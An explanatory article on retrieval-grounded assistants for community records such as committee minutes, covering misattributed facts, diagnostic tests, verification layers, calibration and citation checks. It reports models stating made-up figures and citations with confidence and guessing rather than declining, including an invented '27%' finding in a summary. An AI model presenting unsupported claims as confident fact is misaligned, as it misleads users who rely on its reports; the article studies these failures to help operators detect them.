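# Why assistants that answer from records make confident unsupported claims, and why checking layers miss the ones that resemble true records

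## How an assistant answers from records, and what a verification layer adds

A retrieval-grounded assistant is a language model that receives passages from a fixed body of records and an instruction to answer from them. Engineers call this method retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Companies use it to let people search manuals and contracts by typing a question. People who follow city councils, professional societies and local groups now have assistants that do the same for minutes, rules, archives and members' own contributions. A community-grounded assistant is one that answers from a community's own records.

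These assistants sometimes make claims that their records do not support, in the same even tone as everything else they say. An operator can add a verification layer, a second system that compares each answer with the records before or after the user sees it. This layer catches many unsupported claims, but it most often misses those that differ from a true record in a single name, number, date or link.

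### From the records to the answer

Suppose that a village hall committee has loaded its minutes into an assistant. Two of the entries concern building work:

- Record A, 14 March 2019: the committee voted 7 to 4 to repair the hall roof for £18,400.
- Record B, 11 June 2021: the committee voted 6 to 5 to replace the hall heating for £14,800.

Most of the processing happens before anyone asks a question. Kim et al. (2026), in *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage*, describe the standard procedure. A program cuts the documents into passages, or chunks. An embedding model turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts on similar subjects, and a database stores the embeddings.

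Whoever builds the system decides how long a passage should be. In *Public Perceptions of Public Participation in Local Government*, Yan, Krupnikov and colleagues (2026) built VoicesView, an assistant that answers from public comments at city council meetings in Ann Arbor and Seattle. Each of its passages is everything one resident said in one turn at the microphone, averaging 330 words in Ann Arbor and 163 in Seattle.

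A member now asks, "When did we vote to replace the heating, and how close was it?" The same embedding model turns the question into numbers, and the database returns the passages whose embeddings are most like the question's, typically ranked by a score called cosine similarity. Record B should come back first, and Record A will probably come back too, since it also concerns the committee, the hall, a vote and a sum of money.

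Nearness between embeddings is only a rough guide to relevance. When Yan and colleagues searched with short queries such as "housing", 49.0% of the comments retrieved were relevant. They then had a language model draft an imaginary comment on the topic and searched with the embedding of that draft. This raised the figure to 84.4%, but about one comment in six was still irrelevant.

Finally, a program puts the retrieved passages and the question into one prompt, and the language model writes an answer. *Query-Adaptive Semantic Chunking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses a typical prompt, which instructs the model to answer from the context and to state that the answer cannot be determined if the context is insufficient.

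Instructing a model to answer only from the records doesn't guarantee that it will. The model draws on both the prompt and its training when it generates a reply, and no step in the pipeline forces a given sentence to come from a given passage. In *RARE*, Cho and Lee (2026) tested retrieval on company financial filings. The search found all the necessary passages for about 42% of questions, but the model answered about 56% correctly, and they credit the difference to what it had learned in training. Outside knowledge helped in that test, but it is a problem for an operator who wants answers only from the minutes.

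### A false answer made of real values

The assistant replies to the member: "In June 2021 the committee voted 7 to 4 to replace the hall heating for £14,800."

The date, decision and price come from Record B, but the vote comes from Record A. Every value appears in the minutes, yet the claim is false because the heating was approved by 6 votes to 5. The only wrong detail is the one the member asked about, how close the vote was. Adding up the votes wouldn't reveal the error, because eleven people voted both times.

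This type of error is a misattribution, in which a real value or fact from the records is attached to the wrong person, event, date or measurement. The result is a near-true claim, a false claim that matches a true record in subject and wording but gets one detail or link wrong. Prompts are a weak defence against misattribution. VoicesView sensibly instructs the model never to invent dates, votes, names or outcomes, but the heating answer complies with a literal reading of that rule because the 7 to 4 vote it cites was real, although it concerned a roof and took place two years earlier.

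A cruder mistake would be to claim that the committee voted in 2020 to build a swimming pool. The minutes never mention a pool, so a search for the word finds nothing, and the closest passage a program could find would be about another subject. But the heating claim almost exactly matches a passage in the records, so whoever checks it has to notice that one figure is different.

### Supported and true are different things

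A claim is one statement in an answer that someone can check on its own. It is supported if it appears in the records or follows from them, and unsupported otherwise. Both mistakes above are unsupported claims, because Record B contradicts the heating claim and nothing in the records corresponds to the pool claim. Support is different from truth, which depends on what happened rather than on what anyone recorded.

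A claim can be true even if the source does not support it. In *Large Language Models Hallucination*, Alansari and Luqman (2025) describe a model asked who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*. It correctly names Jane Austen, then adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797, a date that is not in the source text. Austen did finish a first version of the novel that year, so the addition is roughly right, but a reader with only the source could not have known that.

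A record can also support a false claim. VoicesView works from automatic transcripts, and Yan and colleagues warn that speech recognition can produce words nobody spoke, especially where a recording has long stretches without speech. An answer that repeats those words matches the transcript but misreports the meeting. VoicesView filters out the silent stretches and links each comment to its video so that a user can listen. Web sources raise a similar problem. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) found that assistants can appear well grounded while relying on marginal or unverifiable pages.

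A verification layer compares claims with records, so it can check only whether the records support a claim. Suppose the secretary miscounted in June 2021 and the show of hands really was 7 to 4. The assistant's answer would then be true by luck, but the layer would still be correct to flag it. The minutes wouldn't support the answer until someone corrected them.

### Why a community's records are hard to work with

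Different kinds of assistants already draw on a community's records. Civic Roundtable's *AI Answers* uses a community's posts, comments, events, documents and meeting transcripts. *A Virtual Member of a Community of Practice* (2026) describes ATHENA, the Society of Petroleum Engineers' assistant. Members type in insights while they work, and ATHENA has stored more than 2,000 of them to pass on to colleagues with similar tasks.

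These collections are small by the standards of the field. VoicesView searches 647 comments for Ann Arbor and 1,292 for Seattle. Searching so few records takes little compute, but it also means that only one record may answer a given question. If the search misses Record B, the rest of the minutes probably won't contain the answer.

The records also resemble one another. Minutes follow a template, the same people propose and second motions, and the same hall needs repairs every few years. Sveistrys and Kunert (2025), in *PluriHopRAG*, found much the same problem in 191 technical reports on wind turbines, where passages that looked relevant concerned the wrong turbine or the wrong year. Retrieving more passages did not solve it. They found that the average similarity between a passage and its nearest neighbours fell by only 13% as the number of neighbours rose from one to fifty, so a longer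 list of results mostly adds more lookalikes. Practitioners interviewed for *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Industry* (2025) reported the same problem with addresses and product pages.

Cho and Lee measured how much harm resemblance does. They wrote questions that each needed one to four facts, ran nine search methods over four collections, and had a small model, GPT-5 Mini, answer with and without the retrieved passages.

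| Collection | Average similarity between passages | Questions with every needed passage in the top ten | Correct answers without retrieval | Correct answers with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 8.8% | 80.9% | 73.7% | 80.8% |
| Patents | 29.0% | 60.6% | 25.0% | 58.4% |
| Company filings | 35.1% | 42.5% | 42.3% | 55.9% |
| US federal law | 40.7% | 34.8% | 26.1% | 45.8% |

The search did worse when passages were more alike. Four collections are too few to establish a general rule, and they differ in other ways as well. In the company filings, 63.2% of facts also appeared in another passage, which gave the search a second chance to find them. Minutes are probably harder to search in this respect, because a committee tends to record a vote only once.

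As the table's fourth column shows, GPT-5 Mini could answer nearly three quarters of the Wikipedia questions from training alone, but only about a quarter of those on patents or federal law. When the search returned an incomplete set of passages, the model relied on them instead of its training, and got only 9.6% of the Wikipedia questions it could answer unaided right. On the three specialised collections the figure was around 50%. Models often have no knowledge of local facts to fall back on. *LocalBench* (Gao, Xu and Thebault-Spieker, 2025) tested 13 models on 14,782 questions about 526 US counties. The best reached 56.8% on narrative questions, and none reached 15.5% on numerical ones. Web search raised the accuracy of Google's Gemini by 13.6% and lowered that of OpenAI's GPT models by 11.4%.

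Those were 2025 models, and newer ones very likely do better on facts that are somewhere on the public web, but much community knowledge isn't there. Gao, Yousufi and Thebault-Spieker (2026), in *Collective Narrative Grounding*, collected stories from 24 Atlanta residents and asked GPT-5 twenty factual questions based on them, without showing it the stories. It answered four fully correctly. Most of its other answers were partial or vague, and the plainly wrong ones tended to misidentify local officials, conflate nearby places or give outdated details of events. For most of the questions it didn't get fully right, the residents' stories contained the missing fact. This is a good argument for retrieval, but it also means that a model given the wrong minutes has little else to go on, and nothing from training that would make "7 to 4" look odd.

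### Where the verification layer sits

The simplest place for a verification layer is between the assistant and the user. The layer holds each finished answer to check it, so the user waits a little longer. A layer can also check stored answers afterwards. This adds no delay, but somebody may already have acted on a false answer.

The verification layer compares the answer with some text, usually the passages the assistant was given. *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (2026), a set of test questions about a company's internal documents, includes cases in which one document supersedes another. If the search returns only the old one, the assistant presents outdated information as fact, and a layer that checks the answer against the same old document will mark it as supported. To catch the error, the layer needs to search the records itself, and that search can fail in the same ways as the first.

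After the comparison, the layer can pass the answer, flag a doubtful claim for the user or a member of staff, correct the claim, or block the answer. VentureBeat's *Beyond detection* describes two commercial designs. HallOumi, an open-source tool from the start-up Oumi, checks an answer against its sources sentence by sentence. Vectara, which sells retrieval systems to companies, runs a multi-stage pipeline that rewrites the faulty passage instead of only flagging or rejecting it. Correction is attractive because it gives the user a usable answer, but it is also the riskiest of the four actions for near-true claims. A corrector that spots the mismatch in the heating answer could restore the vote to 6 to 5, or it could keep the vote as stated and change the rest of the answer to describe the roof decision, which would give the member a true statement about the wrong decision.

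Vendors also sell verification layers as "guardian agents", a term from the research and advisory firm Gartner that originally had little to do with checking answers. In October 2024, Gartner (2024) predicted that by 2028, 40% of chief information officers would demand guardian agents to "track, oversee, or contain" the results of what AI agents do. An agent is a system that takes actions such as sending a payment or changing a file. The term soon spread to answer checking. In May 2025, Vectara launched a correction tool (SiliconANGLE, *Vectara launches Hallucination Corrector to increase the reliability of enterprise AI*, 2025), which the company's post *Trusted AI* presents as the first of its guardian agents. A month later, Gartner (2025) listed three uses for guardian agents: reviewers, which check AI output for accuracy and acceptable use; monitors, which track actions for later follow-up;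 and protectors, which adjust or block actions as they occur.

Only the reviewer acts as a verification layer, and the market has focused on the other two. According to The Hacker News (2026), Gartner's first market guide to guardian agents, published in February 2026, defines them by their supervision of other agents' actions. A product can fit that definition without comparing a sentence with a record, so buyers should ask what text it reads and what it compares. IT Brew's *Guardian agents are here and ready to disrupt the market* (2026) quotes the guide's analysts warning that supervisory agents without independent safeguards of their own "could inadvertently introduce new errors".

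## Tracing an unsupported claim to its cause

The member who asked about the heating vote has checked the minutes and complained. Someone on the committee now has to find out which part of the assistant failed, because the repair depends on the cause. A better search won't find a vote that the secretary never minuted, and if the search missed the minute, a better model won't help. A verification layer could have stopped the answer without showing the committee what to fix.

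### Four questions, in order

Tracing an unsupported claim starts with the full prompt behind the answer, which consists of the instruction, the retrieved passages, the question and any earlier messages in the conversation. An assistant should store this prompt with every answer, since the same search may return different passages later. The committee can then use the prompt to ask four questions.

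1. Do the records contain the answer? Someone should look through the minutes by hand or with an ordinary word search. The assistant's own search is no use here, because it may be the part that failed. If nobody minuted the heating vote, the only correct reply was that the minutes don't give it.
2. Did the search retrieve the right passage? If Record B is missing from the stored prompt, the fault lies in the search.
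3. Was the passage complete? The program that cuts minutes into passages may have ended one passage after "the committee discussed replacing the heating" and begun the next with the vote. The search can then return a passage about the heating with no vote in it.
4. Did the model follow the passage? If all of Record B was in the prompt and the answer contradicts it, the fault lies in the writing of the answer.

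Checking in this order saves work because a search cannot find a vote that nobody recorded in the minutes, and a model cannot follow a passage it never received. The first "no" is usually the place to begin repairs, but it is rarely the whole explanation. If the search missed Record B, that explains why the model lacked information about the vote. A separate fault led the model to state a vote anyway instead of declining to answer.

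The minutes and the stored prompt will show whether the answer existed, whether the search found it and whether the passage was complete. To learn what the model did with the passage, the committee has to change one thing in the prompt, ask again and compare the answers.

| Test | If the error disappears | If the error returns |
|---|---|---|
| Paste in Record B in place of all the retrieved passages | The model can read the record, so the fault lay in what the search supplied: a missing passage, an incomplete one or a distracting one | The model is not following the record, or the instruction or an earlier message is steering it |
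| Remove all the records | The wrong detail came from the passages | The wrong detail came from training, from the wording of the question or from an earlier message |
| Remove the similar record, Record A, and keep the rest | The model was probably mixing the two records | The wrong detail has another source |
| Restart the conversation with the same passages | An earlier message was steering the answer | The conversation is not the cause |

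Language models usually vary their output from run to run, so one rerun proves little. If the assistant gives the wrong vote three times in ten, five reruns will miss the error about 17% of the time, and ten reruns about 3%. It helps to run the unchanged prompt ten times first to learn how often the error occurs.

Removing all the records gives a clear result for some details but not for others. If "£14,800" still appears in the answer without the minutes, something other than the minutes must be supplying it. But if all eleven members of a committee vote, a motion can pass by only six possible counts, so "7 to 4" could reappear by chance.

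Removing the similar record needs a control, because removing any passage may improve the answer. *Retrieval Augmented Question Answering* (Wang, Ma and Kumar, 2025) found that longer prompts bring in more irrelevant information, which makes the model's answers worse. The committee should put Record A back, remove a passage about something else, and see whether the error returns. A more direct test is to edit Record A in a copy of the prompt so that the roof vote reads 9 to 2. If the assistant then reports that the committee approved the heating by 9 votes to 2, the numbers are coming from Record A.

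The conversation matters because the model reads its own earlier replies along with the minutes. If the member had already asked about the roof, "7 to 4" would be in the prompt from the assistant's earlier reply. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph*, traced how much each fragment of an answer depended on the supplied text and how much on what the model had already written. Unsupported fragments depended more on the model's own words. They measured this within single answers, so it is only a reasonable guess that the same happens across a conversation. To test for it, the committee should keep the passages fixed. If the assistant uses earlier messages to build its search query, restarting the conversation also changes the passages, and the test no longer isolates the effect of the conversation.

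### When the passages fall short

Passages can be about the right subject and still omit the fact needed to answer the question. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) set out to separate the errors models make because they lack information from those they make despite having it. They call a set of passages sufficient if a plausible answer to the question follows from it, and insufficient if it is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory. Sufficiency depends on whether the passages yield any answer, not on whether they support a particular claim. An operator can check it on live questions because judging it doesn't require knowing the correct answer.

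The researchers labelled 115 difficult questions by hand according to whether the accompanying passages were sufficient to answer them. Some of the passages were closely related to the question but didn't answer it. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one worked example, agreed with the human labels 93% of the time. The researchers then used it to label 1,452 questions from three public collections. In MuSiQue, one of these collections, it labelled the passages insufficient for 55.4% of the questions, even though the passages came with the collection rather than from a search.

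Retrieval made the models more likely to answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without passages and 52% with them. For Gemini 1.5 Pro the share fell from 100% to 18.6%, and for GPT-4o only from 34.4% to 31.2%. Some of this drop is intended, since a model should answer when the passages contain the answer. But the models also often answered when the passages didn't contain enough information. The results on the hand-labelled questions were as follows.

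| Model | Wrong, sufficient passages | Declined, sufficient passages | Wrong, insufficient passages | Declined, insufficient passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.3% | 1.6% | 40.4% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 4.8% | 15.4% | 61.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2% | 11.1% | 36.5% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 17.5% | 4.8% | 19.2% | 73.1% |
| Gemma 27B | 25.4% | 3.2% | 34.6% | 55.8% |

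Only 63 of these questions had sufficient passages and 52 did not, so a single question moves the figures by nearly two points, but the models still clearly differ. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most reliable of the five when it had the information, but it gave wrong answers about eleven times as often when it didn't. The wrong-answer rates of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash hardly changed. These are 2024 models, so the results shouldn't be used to choose between their successors. But a model that reads complete passages well may still answer badly when information is missing, so operators need to test both situations.

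Partial passages can even produce more wrong answers than no passages. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) reports that Gemma, an open model from Google, gave wrong answers to 10.2% of questions without passages and to 66.1% with insufficient ones. The two figures cover different questions, because the higher one leaves out every question for which the passages were sufficient. The remaining questions are probably harder, which may explain part of the gap, but probably not most of it, because a model can decline hard questions instead of answering them wrongly.

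Retrieval doesn't make every model give more wrong answers. Joren and colleagues also tested a small model from Mistral on the same questions with and without retrieval. With retrieval, its wrong answers fell from 63.6% to 59.4% on MuSiQue, and from 60.4% to 44.2% on another collection, HotpotQA. These figures mix complete and incomplete passages, so they don't contradict the Gemma result. Mistral's model was already guessing at most questions without any passages, so retrieval had few refusals to turn into wrong answers. This suggests the danger is greater with a model that declines to answer when it has no passages. The committee can find out which kind it has by removing all the records. If the assistant then declines, but invents a vote when it has half of Record B, the partial passage triggers the guess.

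The leading models still answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly when the passages were insufficient. Sometimes they knew the answer from training, sometimes the passages filled the one gap in what they knew, and sometimes they guessed right on a yes-or-no question. Joren and colleagues therefore advise against blocking every answer given with insufficient passages. They combined the sufficiency label with the model's estimate of its chance of being right, and had the system decline to answer when the combined score was too low. Among the questions it still answered, the share of correct answers rose by 2% to 10%.

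That is sensible for an assistant whose operator cares only about correct answers. A committee that wants answers only from its minutes should be stricter, because a correct vote count from outside the minutes is still unsupported and most likely a coincidence.

Google has since built the sufficiency check into a product. In *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG*, Rashtchian and Juan (2026) describe how one model reads the retrieved passages and a draft answer, lists what is missing and starts another search for it. For the heating question, it would ideally note that the passages give the decision and the price but not the vote. In Google's own test, the system correctly answered 90.1% of 824 questions, many of which take several steps to answer, even with three unrelated collections mixed in as distractions.

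The post doesn't split the remaining 9.9% into wrong answers and refusals, the breakdown a cautious operator would most want. Searching again works well when Record B exists and the search missed it, but when the minutes don't contain the vote, the system still has to decline to answer.

### Why models guess

A new committee member who hadn't seen the vote would normally admit it, but a language model often doesn't. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces this partly to the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of text. Some facts, such as birthdays and the hall's votes, follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the paper's mathematics predicts that a model fresh from this stage will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

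A model that lacks the answer could decline to give one, and developers do train models further to make them more truthful. But Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests used to compare models encourage guessing. Most of these tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 5% chance of being right therefore earns 0.05 points on average, while declining earns zero, so guessing always scores higher on average. The researchers examined ten well-known tests and found that nine gave no credit for declining and one gave partial credit.

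Their remedy is to make wrong answers cost something. The tester picks a confidence level, t, and announces that a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, while a correct one still earns one point and "I don't know" earns zero. If a model's chance of being right is p, its average score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

Multiplying by (1 − t) reduces this to p − t, which is positive only when p is greater than t. Answering is therefore worthwhile only when the chance of being right exceeds the announced level.

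Suppose the program that cut up the minutes separated both vote counts from their decisions. The model's input includes "7 to 4" and "6 to 5" but little to show which vote was about the heating, and the model gives 7 to 4 a 60% chance. Under right-or-wrong grading, answering is worth 0.6 points on average and declining is worth nothing, so the model should answer. Now set t at 0.75. The penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3). Answering is now worth 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points on average, so the model should decline. If it gave 7 to 4 an 80% chance, answering would be worth 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, and it should answer.

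Retrieval doesn't remove the incentive to guess. Kalai and colleagues point out that right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess whenever the search finds no clear answer. Asking a model to answer only if it knows isn't enough either. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday with that condition, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

The incentive argument explains what a model can gain by guessing, but not how much of the guessing in today's models comes from this cause. Joren and colleagues provide some direct evidence, though on a small scale. They trained Mistral's small model further on 2,000 questions and their correct answers. On MuSiQue, the share of questions it declined fell from 11.8% to zero. Its correct answers rose from 28.8% to 31.4%, but its wrong answers rose more, from 59.4% to 68.6%. This is what the incentive argument predicts for training that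 never rewards a refusal.

The researchers then repeated the training with "I don't know" in place of a fifth of the answers. The model still declined at most about 2% of questions and answered about 75% incorrectly. The researchers warn that results varied considerably during training, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Still, these examples were not enough to teach the model to decline.

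A village hall committee can't retrain a commercial model, but it can avoid using the same flawed rule to choose one. When it compares models, it should include questions that the minutes don't answer and count a made-up vote as worse than a refusal to answer.

### When the right record is in the prompt

Models also make unsupported claims when they have all the text they need. The best-known measure of this is Vectara's public leaderboard. The company gives each model more than 7,700 articles, one at a time, and asks for a summary based only on the article. The test involves no search, so a missing passage can't explain the errors.

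*GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports that on 22 October 2026, 6.5% to 19.2% of the article summaries written by the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contained something the article didn't support. Some older models did better. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, had a rate of 5.6%, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had a rate of 7.0%, compared with 12.1% for the much newer Gemini 4 Argon. Similarly, when Vectara introduced this version of the test, the newly released Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a lightweight model, had the lowest rate, 3.3%. An operator who switches to a newer model shouldn't assume that it will keep closer to the records.

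These rates count summaries with at least one unsupported detail, so a rate of 12% doesn't mean that 12% of claims are unsupported. Vectara leaves refusals out of the calculation, and longer or more technical articles produce higher rates. An automatic detector grades the summaries, so some of the difference between two models may come from its mistakes. Vectara's *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* gives the limitations of existing detectors as the reason for building a new grader that uses examples annotated by people. The leaderboard also uses one article at a time, so it can't measure how often a model confuses two similar records.

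A model can depart from a text in its own prompt because its answer also depends on what it learned in training. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, calculating each one through many layers. Roughly, attention heads in each layer bring in information from the text so far, including the retrieved passages, and feed-forward networks add information stored in the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Both kinds of information go into the same running total, which is used to produce the next token, so what the model learned in training can outweigh the passage.

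*ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) made an early attempt to measure this competition in Llama 2 7B, a small open model from Meta, using answers that people had already marked as faithful or unfaithful to the retrieved text. For each attention head, the paper measured how close in meaning the model's next token was to the words in the passage that the head weighted most. For each feed-forward network, it compared the model's predictions just before and just after the network, and treated a large change as a large contribution from stored knowledge. Of the 1,024 attention heads, 1,006 scored higher on faithful answers. In the later layers, the feed-forward networks added more stored knowledge to unfaithful answers.

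Those differences alone don't prove causation, so the team also intervened in the model by adding noise to the heads that specialise in copying and amplifying the feed-forward networks most closely tied to errors. Both changes disrupted faithful answers more than the same changes to other heads and networks did. The team also found that the heads usually picked out the right part of the passage, but the model more often lost the information later in the calculation. Telling the model to read the passages carefully may therefore help less than one would hope.

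Yeh, Li and Mallick (2025), in *LUMINA*, measured the same two influences without selecting particular heads or layers. They replaced the retrieved passages with random ones and calculated how much the model's predictions for each token changed. If the predictions barely changed, the passages had contributed little. To estimate how much the model used stored knowledge, they looked at how late in the layers it settled on its final choice, reasoning that late changes mean it is still adding its own information. An answer got a high score if it relied heavily on stored knowledge and little on the passages.

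They tested the score on four small open models. Given an unfaithful answer and a faithful one, it ranked the unfaithful answer higher 92% to 99% of the time on one set of test answers and 74% to 86% on another. The lower range may understate the method's accuracy, since the team looked at 40 of its mistakes on that set and traced most to wrong labels or poor passages in the data. It is uncertain how well either study's findings apply to the far larger models behind most assistants today.

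An operator who uses a commercial model usually can't look inside it, but can use the swap from LUMINA and replace the retrieved minutes with unrelated ones. This is often a better test than removing all the records, because the prompt keeps its usual length and form. If the model still makes the same claim, the claim didn't come from the retrieved minutes.

For a question about a well-known subject, this test will sometimes show that a model is ignoring the passages and answering from training. But the model learned little about the hall's votes in training, and the wrong number in the heating answer came from the prompt. A method that flags answers for relying too little on the passages would probably miss this error, because "7 to 4" depends entirely on them.

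### How two similar records become one answer

Neither ReDeEP nor LUMINA tested for this kind of mix-up, but the way models copy text suggests how it could happen. The model writes from left to right, so when it reaches the vote count, it has already written "In June 2021 the committee voted". In both records, "the committee voted" is followed by a number, and the words that identify the decision come after that number. An attention head that copies earlier text therefore has two good candidates. The date and the word "heating" in the question favour Record B, but if they carry too little weight, the model writes the other record's "7 to 4". It can then return to Record B for the rest, "to replace the hall heating for £14,800", and the finished sentence reads as smoothly as the true one.

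Cutting the minutes in the wrong place can remove even those clues. Joren and colleagues count a passage with two plausible answers as sufficient only if it contains something that tells the answers apart. In their example, the question is which country Ali lives in. "Ali lives in Paris" doesn't settle it, because there is also a Paris in Texas, but adding a sentence about taking the train from Paris to Marseille does. Records A and B meet this standard when they are whole, because each names its decision. If the cut leaves two vote counts without dates or decisions, the records no longer meet it, and the model can only guess.

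The two causes need different repairs, and the tests can distinguish them. Suppose the stored prompt contains both records in full, and ten runs of it give "7 to 4" four times. With Record B alone, all ten runs give the correct vote. They are also correct when only Record A is removed, but the error returns when the committee restores Record A and removes a passage about the car park instead. When someone changes the roof vote to 9 to 2 in a copy of the prompt, the wrong answers change to "9 to 2" as well. The search retrieved Record B in full and the model can read it, but the model can't reliably keep Record A out of an answer about Record B.

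Retrieving more passages would probably make the problem worse by adding more lookalikes. It makes more sense to try sending fewer, or having the model copy out the entry it is relying on before it answers. If the stored prompt had shown vote counts separated from their decisions, the committee would need to change how the program divides the minutes so that every passage includes its date and subject. After either repair, the committee should rerun the heating question and also ask about the roof, because a model that confuses the two records can just as easily report that the roof repair passed by 6 votes to 5.

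## Why confident wording and citations do not show that a claim is supported

Before checking the minutes, the member had little reason to doubt the heating answer. It was worded as plainly as a correct one, and many assistants would have linked to Record B beneath it. Most readers judge an answer by its tone and sources because they hoped to avoid reading the records. A confident tone and a citation are not good evidence that the records support the answer, though the citation becomes useful once somebody opens the source.

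### Tone and stated confidence

A language model learns to write from books, articles and reports, which mostly state things without hedging. Developers then train it further to give replies that people find fluent, direct and complete. A model trained this way can write either "the committee voted 6 to 5" or "the committee voted 7 to 4", and no step in the training reliably makes its wording more hesitant when the records disagree. Grading that rewards guessing adds to the problem, because a hedged guess scores no higher than an unhedged one.

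Exact figures make a confident tone more convincing. Illingworth (2026), in *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, describes asking Claude to summarise a study he had co-written on poetry workshops about environmental change. Claude wrote that poetry boosts memory by 27%. The study didn't cover memory and contained no such figure. He writes that he couldn't have known this from the summary if the paper had been somebody else's.

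An operator can ask the model to give a percentage with each answer, in the hope that the number will expose a guess that the prose hides. To test such numbers, researchers group answers by stated confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that are correct. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap, weighted by the size of each group:

ECE = Σ (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |share correct − average confidence|

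Suppose an assistant gives 80 answers at 90% confidence, of which 40 are correct, and 20 answers at 60% confidence, of which 12 are correct. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.4 and 0, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.32.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, measured how closely confidence matched accuracy in four small open models answering from retrieved Wikipedia passages. Every model had an expected calibration error (ECE) above 0.4 when averaged over four sets of questions, and they cite earlier work that treats anything above 0.25 as unsatisfactory. An operator could correct consistent overconfidence by lowering every score, but the scores also ranked answers poorly. Given one correct and one incorrect answer, the models assigned the correct one higher confidence only 55% to 68% of the time on average, compared with 50% by chance.

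The team then gave two of the models a passage containing the right answer, either alone or with two others. When the extra passages supported a wrong answer, the models made more mistakes but stated about the same confidence as they did without them. When the extra passages were irrelevant, or were on the subject but didn't help answer the question, average confidence went up. Record A is a passage of that last kind for anyone asking about the heating, so including it could make an assistant sound surer while also supplying the wrong vote.

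The team's training method, also called *NOVA*, used about 2,000 examples and improved ECE by 10.9% on questions like those in training and by 8.0% on others. One of its rules is that a model should fall back on its own knowledge when passages conflict. That may suit questions about well-known facts, but an assistant that answers from local minutes should report the conflict instead.

Asking a model to reconsider its answer improves calibration less than training it to state its confidence. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), a self-evaluation prompt cut a measure of overconfident wrong answers from 88.5 to 39.7 but lowered expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, only from 0.357 to 0.340. Training lowered ECE to 0.036, but the trained model still matched the expected answer only 27.4% of the time.

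Larger models with good evidence can do much better on a related task. In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025), models sorted scientific statements by how much confidence they deserve, and web search raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 48.7% to 89.3%. But judging how well established a statement is differs from noticing one's own copying error, so an operator who wants to rely on a model's stated confidence should first test it on questions about their own records.

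### Sources that do not exist

A citation can fail because the source doesn't exist, because it exists but doesn't support the claim, or because the assistant attached it after settling on the claim. Invented sources are the easiest to catch. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tried to open the web addresses that ten models and research agents had cited. Between 5% and 18% didn't open, and 3% to 13% of all the cited addresses also had no record in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, which suggests that the models had made them up. The archive is incomplete, so some of those pages may once have existed.

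The same team gave newer models a tool for testing links before answering. GPT-5.1's share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6%. GPT-5-nano, a much smaller model, called the tool but kept proposing links that the tool had already flagged.

Citations are easier to check when an assistant answers from a fixed body of records. If every record has an identifier, an ordinary program can reject any citation whose identifier isn't in the database. This catches invented records, but the heating answer would still pass because Record B exists. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, warns that the usual display of citations often shows only whether a source exists.

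### Real sources that do not support the claim

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) was an early audit of this problem in four search products. Human judges measured citation recall, the share of statements that the citations fully supported, and citation precision, the share of citations that supported their statement. Average precision was 74.5%, so about a quarter of the citations did not support their statements. Bing Chat had the highest precision, 89.5%, but its recall was only 58.7%, so about two in five of its statements lacked full support.

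Medical answers showed a similar weakness two years later. In *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) used a system called SourceCheckup to check 58,000 pairs of statements and sources from seven models. Depending on the model, the cited sources did not fully support 50% to 90% of answers. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements were unsupported, and nearly half of answers contained at least one unsupported statement. If these statements were spread randomly, about two-thirds of answers would contain one even if each answer had only three statements, so they probably cluster in certain answers.

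Links have improved more than the claims attached to them. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models write research reports from the web, then tested whether each cited link opened, whether the page was on the subject of the claim, and whether it supported the facts. These are six of the models:

| Model | Link opened | Page on the right subject | Page supported the facts |
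|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

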